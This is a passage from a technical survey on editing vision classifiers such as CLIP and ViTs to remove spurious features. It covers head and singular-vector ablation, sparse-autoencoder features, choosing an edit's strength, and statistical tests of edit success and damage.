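Choosing the heads by their descriptions clearly helped, but the benefit varied a great deal between networks. In the medium network, accuracy rose by 25.2 points, a large gain for an edit that required only reading some descriptions. The best random removal gained 10 points in that network, and in the small network it produced more than half of the improvement that removing the chosen heads did. In the large network, the edited classifier still misclassified most pictures in its worst group.

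### Removing singular vectors inside the heads

A head that responds to locations may also carry information about birds. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, therefore edit parts of a head with a method called SITH. A head transforms the activations it gathers with a table of weights W, which they split as follows:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In this formula, the head multiplies incoming activations, written as a row, by W. Each term is one channel, which projects the activations onto u, multiplies the result by the *singular value* σ, and outputs it along v. Setting σ to zero removes that channel and leaves the others unchanged. This changes the weights, so no intervention is needed when the network runs.

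Each head in ViT-L/14 has 64 channels, so the last four layers have 4,096 in total, too many to label by hand. Instead, a program describes each v with five concepts from a dictionary of more than a million, favouring concepts that fit together. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how closely those concepts relate to backgrounds or locations, and SITH switches off every channel rated 3 or higher.

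Gentile and colleagues compared this with removing whole heads in the same network. The random control switched off as many channels as SITH did, and its figures are averages over five runs.

| Edit to ViT-L/14 | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Random channels closed | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Location heads set to zero | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Background channels closed (SITH) | 82.7 | 70.6 |

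SITH scored 2.6 points higher in the worst group and 0.9 points higher overall. However, the head removal in this comparison set each contribution to zero. Gandelsman and colleagues instead replaced each contribution with an average and reported 72.9%, which is higher than SITH's result.

The choice between zero and an average can matter because a head may add to a class's score for every picture. Suppose a head adds 5 to the "waterbird" score when there is water and 3 when there is land. Replacing both with the average, 4, removes the effect of the background and leaves the typical score unchanged. Replacing both with 0 also removes that effect but makes "waterbird" less likely for every picture. The 4.9-point difference between the two head-removal results could have other causes, such as a different selection of heads. But it is larger than SITH's lead, so that lead is weak evidence that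 smaller units work better.

Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to damage, because the bird and background conflict in half of the Waterbirds test pictures. The scores don't measure whether the edited CLIP can still recognise places. A bird classifier doesn't need to, but CLIP is a general-purpose network, and someone might use the same edited copy to sort holiday photographs.

### One feature for each ImageNet class

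*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to image classifiers with many labels. The method fits an autoencoder at every layer of a vision transformer and traces a label back through the network. It starts with the three features in the last layer that contribute most to the label's score, then finds the three in the previous layer that contribute most to those, and so on.

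For "freight car", the trace led to features for graffiti, containers and wheels. Many freight cars in ImageNet have graffiti, so graffiti is a spurious feature for this label. The researchers ran the same trace on one picture from each of seven classes with known spurious features, and ablated one feature per class.

To measure edit success, they used pictures that contain the spurious feature but not the object, such as a wall with graffiti. For the class "freight car", the AUC is the probability that a random picture of a freight car gets a higher "freight car" score than a random picture with graffiti but no freight car. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing. Ablating one feature raised the average AUC over the classes from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy on ImageNet went from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix, which analyses all of a class's training pictures, reached 0.917 with the same accuracy,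 so ablating one feature achieved about four-fifths of SpuFix's improvement.

This is the most encouraging result for locality in this group, because the accuracy figure covers many labels that the edit should not affect. But the seven edited classes make up only 350 of the 50,000 test pictures, so their clean pictures, such as freight cars without graffiti, need a separate score.

### Do smaller units cause less damage?

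The argument for small units is that disabling a mixed unit, one that represents several things, affects all of them. Some of CLIP's heads are clearly mixed. The top descriptions for one head include dogs, toddlers, a waterfront and sports, so removing it to suppress water would affect much more than water. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) sorts the heads relevant to Waterbirds into those associated with the bird, the background or both. Sorting cannot separate the bird from the background within a mixed head, but using smaller units might.

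Smaller units can also mix concepts. A head's singular vectors are always at right angles to one another, so they cannot exactly match features whose directions overlap, as those for water and waterbirds might. Gentile and colleagues describe one channel with the concepts "ocean beach", "surf culture" and "southern california", which combine scenery, a pastime and a place. They also suspect that some channels carry information that no combination of concepts describes.

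SHIFT's comparison of autoencoder features with neurons shows that features are more efficient units for an editor who can disable only a few. Ablating 55 neurons left accuracy on conflicting biographies at 52.3%, but 55 may have been too few. In a separate test on grammar, Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 units from their autoencoders explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. They also replaced the neurons with their averages but set the features to zero. The comparison doesn't show that features cause less damage for the same reduction in reliance on gender, and the neuron edit lost less accuracy on aligned biographies (0.6 points, compared with 6.5 for the features chosen using labels).

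Very small units also make it easier to miss some of the spurious feature. An edit that does so looks local partly because it is incomplete. Waterbirds uses both oceans and lakes as water backgrounds. If an autoencoder has a separate feature for each and the editor disables only the one for lakes, the classifier will still mislabel sparrows over the ocean. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* lists this kind of splitting among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. Gentile and colleagues mention a related failure, in which a general feature doesn't activate because a more specific one has taken its place. For example, a "water" feature might stay at zero in a picture of a harbour because a "harbour" feature is active, so disabling "water" would not change the classifier's output for that picture.

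Another of SITH's experiments may illustrate this. Gentile and colleagues tried to make CLIP return harmless pictures and captions even when the search query was violent or sexual. After the edit, the share of harmless searches with the right result in the top ten barely changed, going from 75.1% to 74.5% for text queries and from 77.0% to 77.3% for picture queries. The share for harmful searches rose only slightly, from 29.3% to 29.5% for text and from 38.9% to 40.4% for pictures.

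The remainder e is a further problem with autoencoders. In the networks of Marks and colleagues, it accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. Autoencoders in the residual replacement study could leave up to 15% unexplained. A remainder of this size can matter a great deal, since in the earlier LEACE example, changing less than 0.4% of the variation reversed a classifier's fault.

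An editor can discard the remainder or keep it. Discarding it changes the network before any feature is disabled, and Marks and colleagues found that removing the remainders from the main stream of activations severely disrupted their model. They kept the remainders for SHIFT, so the network behaves exactly as before until someone disables a feature. But any spurious signal in the remainders survives the edit and can't be inspected feature by feature. Little of it appears to have survived in SHIFT's case, since the gender score after the edit was 54.0%.

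Descriptions of units are uncertain as well. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that autoencoders whose directions hardly moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. A feature can also match its description but play no part in the network's decision. Ranking features by their effect on the output, as SHIFT does, guards against this because an unused feature has no effect. The editor should still check the result by ablating the feature and measuring accuracy on both conflicting and clean inputs.

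Finally, using smaller units would not protect zebra classification in the earlier example, because ablating even a perfectly isolated stripe feature removes it for every label.

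## Setting the edit's strength and deciding whether to accept it

Most edits can be applied at partial strength. A projection can subtract half of the component along a direction, an ablation can halve a feature's strength instead of zeroing it, and an editor can switch off five units or fifty. Each setting balances edit success and edit locality differently, and the editor has to pick one or reject the edit.

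### The selection procedure

The requirements should be in writing before anyone sees a result:

1. Set a floor for edit success and a ceiling for damage, for example at least 90% accuracy on conflicting pictures and at most one point lost on clean ones.
2. Apply the edit at a range of strengths, from no change to full removal.
3. Measure both goals on validation pictures at each strength, and plot one against the other.
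4. Discard every setting that another setting beats on both goals.
5. Choose among the remaining settings that meet both limits. If there are none, reject the edit or try another method.
6. Measure the chosen setting once, on test pictures that played no part in the edit or the choice.

Limits chosen afterwards are easy to bend. An editor who has just measured 86% may well decide that 85% was enough.

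The last step is necessary because the best validation score is partly luck. Suppose 20 settings are all truly 90% accurate, and the editor tests each on its own set of 100 pictures. The best of the 20 will score about 95% on average. This overestimate is smaller, but doesn't disappear, when the editor tests all the settings on the same pictures, because they then make mostly the same errors.

The editor should also record accuracy on aligned pictures, since an edit can over-correct. In the earlier sticking-plaster illustration, with an overlap of 0.6, subtracting 10% more than the full amount raises accuracy on conflicting pictures from 94.5% to 97.0%. But accuracy on aligned pictures drops to 87.1%, because the plaster now counts against the label it used to support. The single-weight edit over-corrected in a similar way.

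### Blending old and new weights

For an edit that changes weights, a simple way to vary the strength is to blend the old weights W with the edited weights W′:

blended weights = (1 − α)W + αW′

The editor makes the edit once and can then test any α between 0 and 1. Ilharco and colleagues had already used blending after fine-tuning whole networks. In *Robustness of Edited Neural Networks*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) found that blending also works for edits to a single layer.

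For the rank-one edit, blending multiplies the added term by α. This shrinks the intended change and the side effects in that layer by the same proportion, so the spillover ratio stays the same. Blending can still improve the balance between edit success and locality, because a label flips only when another label's score exceeds it, and on many clean pictures the top label leads by a wide margin.

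Brown and colleagues repeated the snowy-road edit of Santurkar and colleagues and plotted accuracy on ImageNet against accuracy on vehicles in snow as α increased. ImageNet accuracy generally fell as snow accuracy rose. The curves were roughly concave, so the first gains on snow reduced ImageNet accuracy only a little and the last gains reduced it more. The curves also differed between layers, so an editor may have to repeat the sweep over α for each candidate layer. The usual alternative is early stopping, which halts the optimisation when validation accuracy on the two tasks reaches the desired balance.

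They also tested the edited networks on altered images, such as blurred photographs, paintings and drawings. All editing methods made the networks less accurate on these images. Edits that changed less of the network often reduced accuracy less, although at some layers a single-layer edit did worse than fine-tuning the whole network. A test set of clean photographs would not reveal this loss, so an editor should add some blurred or otherwise degraded ones.

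The study has two acknowledged flaws. First, some pictures used for editing came from the ImageNet validation set, and the test images included corrupted copies of that set. The overlap averaged about 0.2% of the set and would probably have made the edited networks look better, so it doesn't explain the loss. Second, the study's version of the rank-one method subtracted the average from the keys, unlike the original, so comparisons with that method are less certain.

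### A damage cap, a success floor or a weighted sum

When several settings meet both limits, or only one goal has a firm requirement, the editor can choose a setting using one of three common rules.

With a *damage cap*, one sets the largest acceptable loss and picks the most successful setting within it. This suits a network that many people already use for other purposes, such as CLIP, because a small loss affects everyone and the fault affects few. Santurkar and colleagues used a strict cap, and Yang and colleagues used a much looser one. An edit can stay within the cap and still achieve almost nothing, like edit C in the invented bird example.

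A *success floor* is the smallest acceptable correction, and the rule is to choose the least damaging setting that reaches it. This suits a dangerous fault, such as missing a melanoma because there is a plaster beside it. Without a separate limit on damage, the rule allows any amount needed to reach the floor.

A *weighted sum* adds the two goals together. If all errors are equally costly and a share p of the pictures in use are conflicting, with the rest clean, the natural choice is:

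total = (1 − p) × accuracy on clean pictures + p × accuracy on conflicting pictures

A weighted sum suits cases where the editor knows how common each kind of picture is and how serious each error is. But it always ranks one setting best, even if every setting is unacceptable. In the plaster illustration with p = 5%, the best total is at a strength of about 0.7. At that strength, accuracy on conflicting pictures is only 77% and clean accuracy has fallen by 1.1 points, so the setting fails both of the example limits above. A weighted sum also tends to skip middle settings when the trade-off curve is not concave, even if one of them is the only setting that meets both limits.

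For most corrections of spurious features, I expect separate limits on edit success and edit locality to be safer than a sum of the two scores, because a good score on one then can't make up for an unacceptable score on the other.

### A worked decision

The plaster example illustrates the whole procedure, using the sample limits of at least 90% accuracy on conflicting pictures and a loss of at most one percentage point on clean ones. The overlap between the class and plaster directions is again 0.6. The table gives accuracy in percent.

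| Edit | Clean | Conflicting | Points lost on clean | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7 | 15.9 | 0 | Too little success |
| Strength 0.5 | 97.3 | 56.5 | 0.5 | Too little success |
| Strength 0.66 | 96.8 | 73.0 | 1.0 | Too little success |
| Strength 0.89 | 95.5 | 90.0 | 2.2 | Too much damage |
| Full removal | 94.5 | 94.5 | 3.2 | Too much damage |
| Full removal if detected (95% caught, 2% false alarms) | 97.7 | 90.6 | 0.1 | Accept |
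| Full removal if detected (90% caught, 2% false alarms) | 97.7 | 86.7 | 0.1 | Too little success |

When the edit applies to every picture, no strength is acceptable, because the damage reaches one point at a strength of about 0.67 and edit success doesn't reach 90% until about 0.89.

Applying full removal only when a detector finds a plaster solves the problem, provided that the detector is good enough. Suppose it catches 95% of the plasters and gives false alarms on 2% of clean pictures, and its mistakes are independent of the classifier's. Accuracy is then:

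conflicting: 0.95 × 94.5 + 0.05 × 15.9 = 90.6

clean: 0.98 × 97.7 + 0.02 × 94.5 = 97.7

The edit passes, but only just. The detector has to catch at least 94.3% of plasters. At 94%, the edit already fails.

False alarms matter much less here, because full removal lowers accuracy on clean pictures by only 3.2 points on average. The detector could give false alarms on 31% of clean pictures before the loss reached one point. The editor should therefore make the detector more sensitive. If that raised detection to 99% and false alarms to 20%, accuracy would be 93.7% on conflicting pictures and 97.1% on clean ones, and the edit would pass comfortably.

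The assumption of independence also affects the decision whether to accept the edit. In the worst case, every false alarm in the original detector's 2% turns a right answer into a wrong one, and accuracy on clean pictures falls by two points. If the edited network would have correctly handled all the plasters the detector misses, accuracy on conflicting pictures could fall as low as 89.5%. The editor should therefore test the detector and classifier together instead of multiplying their separate scores.

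Accuracy on aligned pictures falls from 100.0% to 94.8%. The limits allow this because aligned pictures are in the edit scope, but losing the plaster as a cue explains only part of the drop. The same network correctly classifies 97.7% of pictures with no plaster, so about three points of the drop come from damage to the class signal.

### The feature in another form or place

An edit can meet both limits in a test with beige plasters and still fail on blue ones. The test should therefore vary the feature's appearance and position, as Yang and colleagues did when they moved the Firefox logo to other parts of the picture.

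Many ImageNet training pictures labelled "carton" have a watermark in Chinese giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, put a transparent watermark with different Chinese text on every validation picture. A standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4% overall but rose by 40 points on cartons. The network was apparently responding to the presence of a watermark, whatever its wording. No carton in the ordinary validation set has a watermark, so that set can't show whether an edit has corrected the fault.

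Anyone who tests an edited classifier on pictures made with an image generator should check that the generator really changed the feature. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) used a generator to replace backgrounds, but only 14% to 43% of the pictures that passed an automatic check had the other type of background. A classifier could look robust on such pictures because most of them still show the original type.

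The feature's influence can also move to other places inside the network. Wang and Lu ran each picture through a classifier twice, with and without the feature. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations in the feature's region with those from the run without it. They then measured how much of the feature's effect on the predicted label's score this removed:

share removed = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score without the feature)

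In early layers, the replacement removed most of the effect. In later layers it removed little, because the influence had spread beyond the region. Wang and Lu call this *lock-in*. It begins at the first layer where the share of the effect removed falls to 0.2 or less and stays there for three layers. They found it in 86% to 93% of the cases they tested, with a median onset 57% to 66% of the way through the network. An editor who corrects only the region around a plaster should therefore do so in an early or middle layer.

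After lock-in, a later edit could still correct the feature's influence by acting on the whole image. Part of the result also follows from how vision transformers work. Many base the label on a separate summary token, which Wang and Lu never replaced, so changing the image regions at the last layer could have no effect.

Wang and Lu also measured how much of the feature's influence remained after correction. Their *residual* is the distance between the corrected prediction and the prediction without the feature, divided by the same distance before correction. The table gives their results for Waterbirds, averaged over two types of network. In the last two rows, a small added network reconstructs what the activations in the background region would be without the feature.

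| Method | Worst group | Aligned | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.8 | 98.1 | 0.89 |
| Group DRO | 91.0 | 95.8 | 0.64 |
| DFR | 89.8 | 97.0 | 0.61 |
| Feature removed from the picture | 85.7 | 93.0 | 0.36 |
| Reconstruction at one fixed layer | 91.4 | 96.9 | 0.27 |
| Reconstruction at a layer chosen for each picture | 93.8 | 97.2 | 0.14 |

Group DRO and reconstruction at a fixed layer differ by only 0.4 points in worst-group accuracy, but group DRO leaves a residual more than twice as large. A classifier can therefore have high worst-group accuracy while the spurious feature still has considerable influence on its confidence. Removing the feature from the picture left a smaller residual than DFR but did more harm to aligned pictures, so a low residual isn't enough to accept an edit either.

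The exact residuals should be treated with some caution. An uncorrected network should score 1 by the definition, but the table gives 0.89. The reconstruction methods also had an advantage, because their training explicitly rewarded predictions close to those made without the feature.

### Another spurious feature

Correcting one spurious feature can expose the classifier's reliance on another. Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to test for this. Each picture shows a car, a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The classifier must tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of training pictures, and both fail to match it in only 0.25%.

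When both the background and an object in a picture can mislead a classifier, worst-group accuracy usually reflects only the pictures where both do. Li and colleagues therefore report three gaps: the accuracy lost when only the background is misleading, when only the object is, and when both are. They found that methods for reducing reliance on one feature often increased reliance on another. Alavi later tested Just Train Twice on UrbanCars and found that it closed the background gap but widened the object gap to 16.4 points.

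Alavi offers an explanation that doesn't require the network to rely more heavily on the second feature. In a simplified linear model, a picture gets the right label if its margin is positive:

margin = core strength + strengths of features pointing to the right label − strengths of features pointing to the wrong label

Suppose the bird has a strength of 2, the background 3 and a watermark 2.5. In a picture where only the watermark is misleading, the margin is 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5, and the label is right. After an edit removes the background's influence, the margin is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the label is wrong. The watermark's influence hasn't changed, but the background no longer offsets it. When both features are misleading, the margin rises from −3.5 to −0.5, so the label is wrong before and after the edit. Worst-group accuracy would stay at zero, while the classifier would start mislabeling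 a group it used to label correctly.

This can happen even if an edit leaves all other weights unchanged. Khani and Liang described a different process, in which training shifts weight from one feature to another.

Alavi tested the prediction on a version of Waterbirds with both backgrounds and watermarks. Retraining with randomly swapped backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Retraining with random watermarks lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Yet worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with swapped backgrounds, 85.8% with random watermarks, and 98.2% when the retraining covered both features. The size of the effect may differ for edits made after training, but Alavi's advice to report every group still applies.

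An editor looking for further spurious features should measure changes in score as well as changes in label. Alavi trained networks on pictures with eight redundant spurious features. Changing one feature at a time rarely changed the label, because the other seven outweighed it, and a test that counted changed labels found none of them in three of five runs. A test based on scores found all eight.

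### Pictures for which the new answer is wrong

If an editor corrects the classifier using ducks in forests and then tests it only on other ducks in forests, the classifier will get a perfect score even if it has learned "forest means waterbird". The green-box test by Bareeva and colleagues had this weakness. The editor also needs to test the classifier on sparrows in forests, for which "waterbird" is wrong.

 

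Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* how misleading such one-sided tests can be. They studied only language models, so their figures don't measure how often image edits fail. In one example, they edited a model to give English as the mother language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, then asked it to complete a sentence stating what her mother language is *not*.

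After editing with each of nine methods, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to 95.6–98.4% of the ordinary questions in one dataset, but also to 66.9–76.7% of the negated questions, where that answer was wrong. On another dataset, it gave the new answer to only 4.2–8.2% of the negated questions. Some of these errors may reflect difficulty with negation that the model had before the edit.

### Damage in one class

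Comparing the old and new predictions for each label can reveal damage that the average doesn't show, but with 1,000 labels it will also produce false alarms. If an edit breaks 1% of predictions at random and each label has 50 test pictures, one or two labels will have four or more broken predictions by chance, which lowers their accuracy by at least eight percentage points.

The labels with the largest accuracy losses should be tested again on newly collected pictures. A real loss should reappear. The new errors may also reveal the cause. If the classifier mislabels zebras only as horses, this suggests that the edit removed its ability to recognize stripes. Errors scattered over many labels suggest a more general disturbance.

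### Test sets that are too small

Finding no damage in a small test set is weak evidence that there is none. If an edit breaks none of n clean pictures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share it would break in general is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no new errors, the limit is 5.8% for 50 pictures and falls below 1% at 299 pictures. Alavi uses the same kind of limit to audit altered pictures, checking a random sample for changes to the bird itself and rejecting a type of alteration if the limit is too high.

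When an edit breaks some predictions and corrects others, the editor should count both. Suppose an edit tested on 2,000 clean pictures breaks 20 correct predictions and fixes 8 wrong ones. The net loss is 12 pictures, or 0.6 percentage points, which is within a ceiling of one point. But the upper 95% confidence limit on the loss is about 1.03 points, so the test doesn't quite show that the loss is within the ceiling.

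Confirming that an edit passes takes a very large test set if it passes only barely. In the worked decision, the first detector gave 90.6% accuracy on conflicting pictures, just above the 90% floor. If a test produced exactly that figure, it would need about 6,700 conflicting pictures to put the lower 95% limit above the floor. The more sensitive detector gave 93.7%, which would need only about 115. Conflicting pictures are usually the hardest to find, so an editor with only a few hundred should look for an edit with a wider margin.
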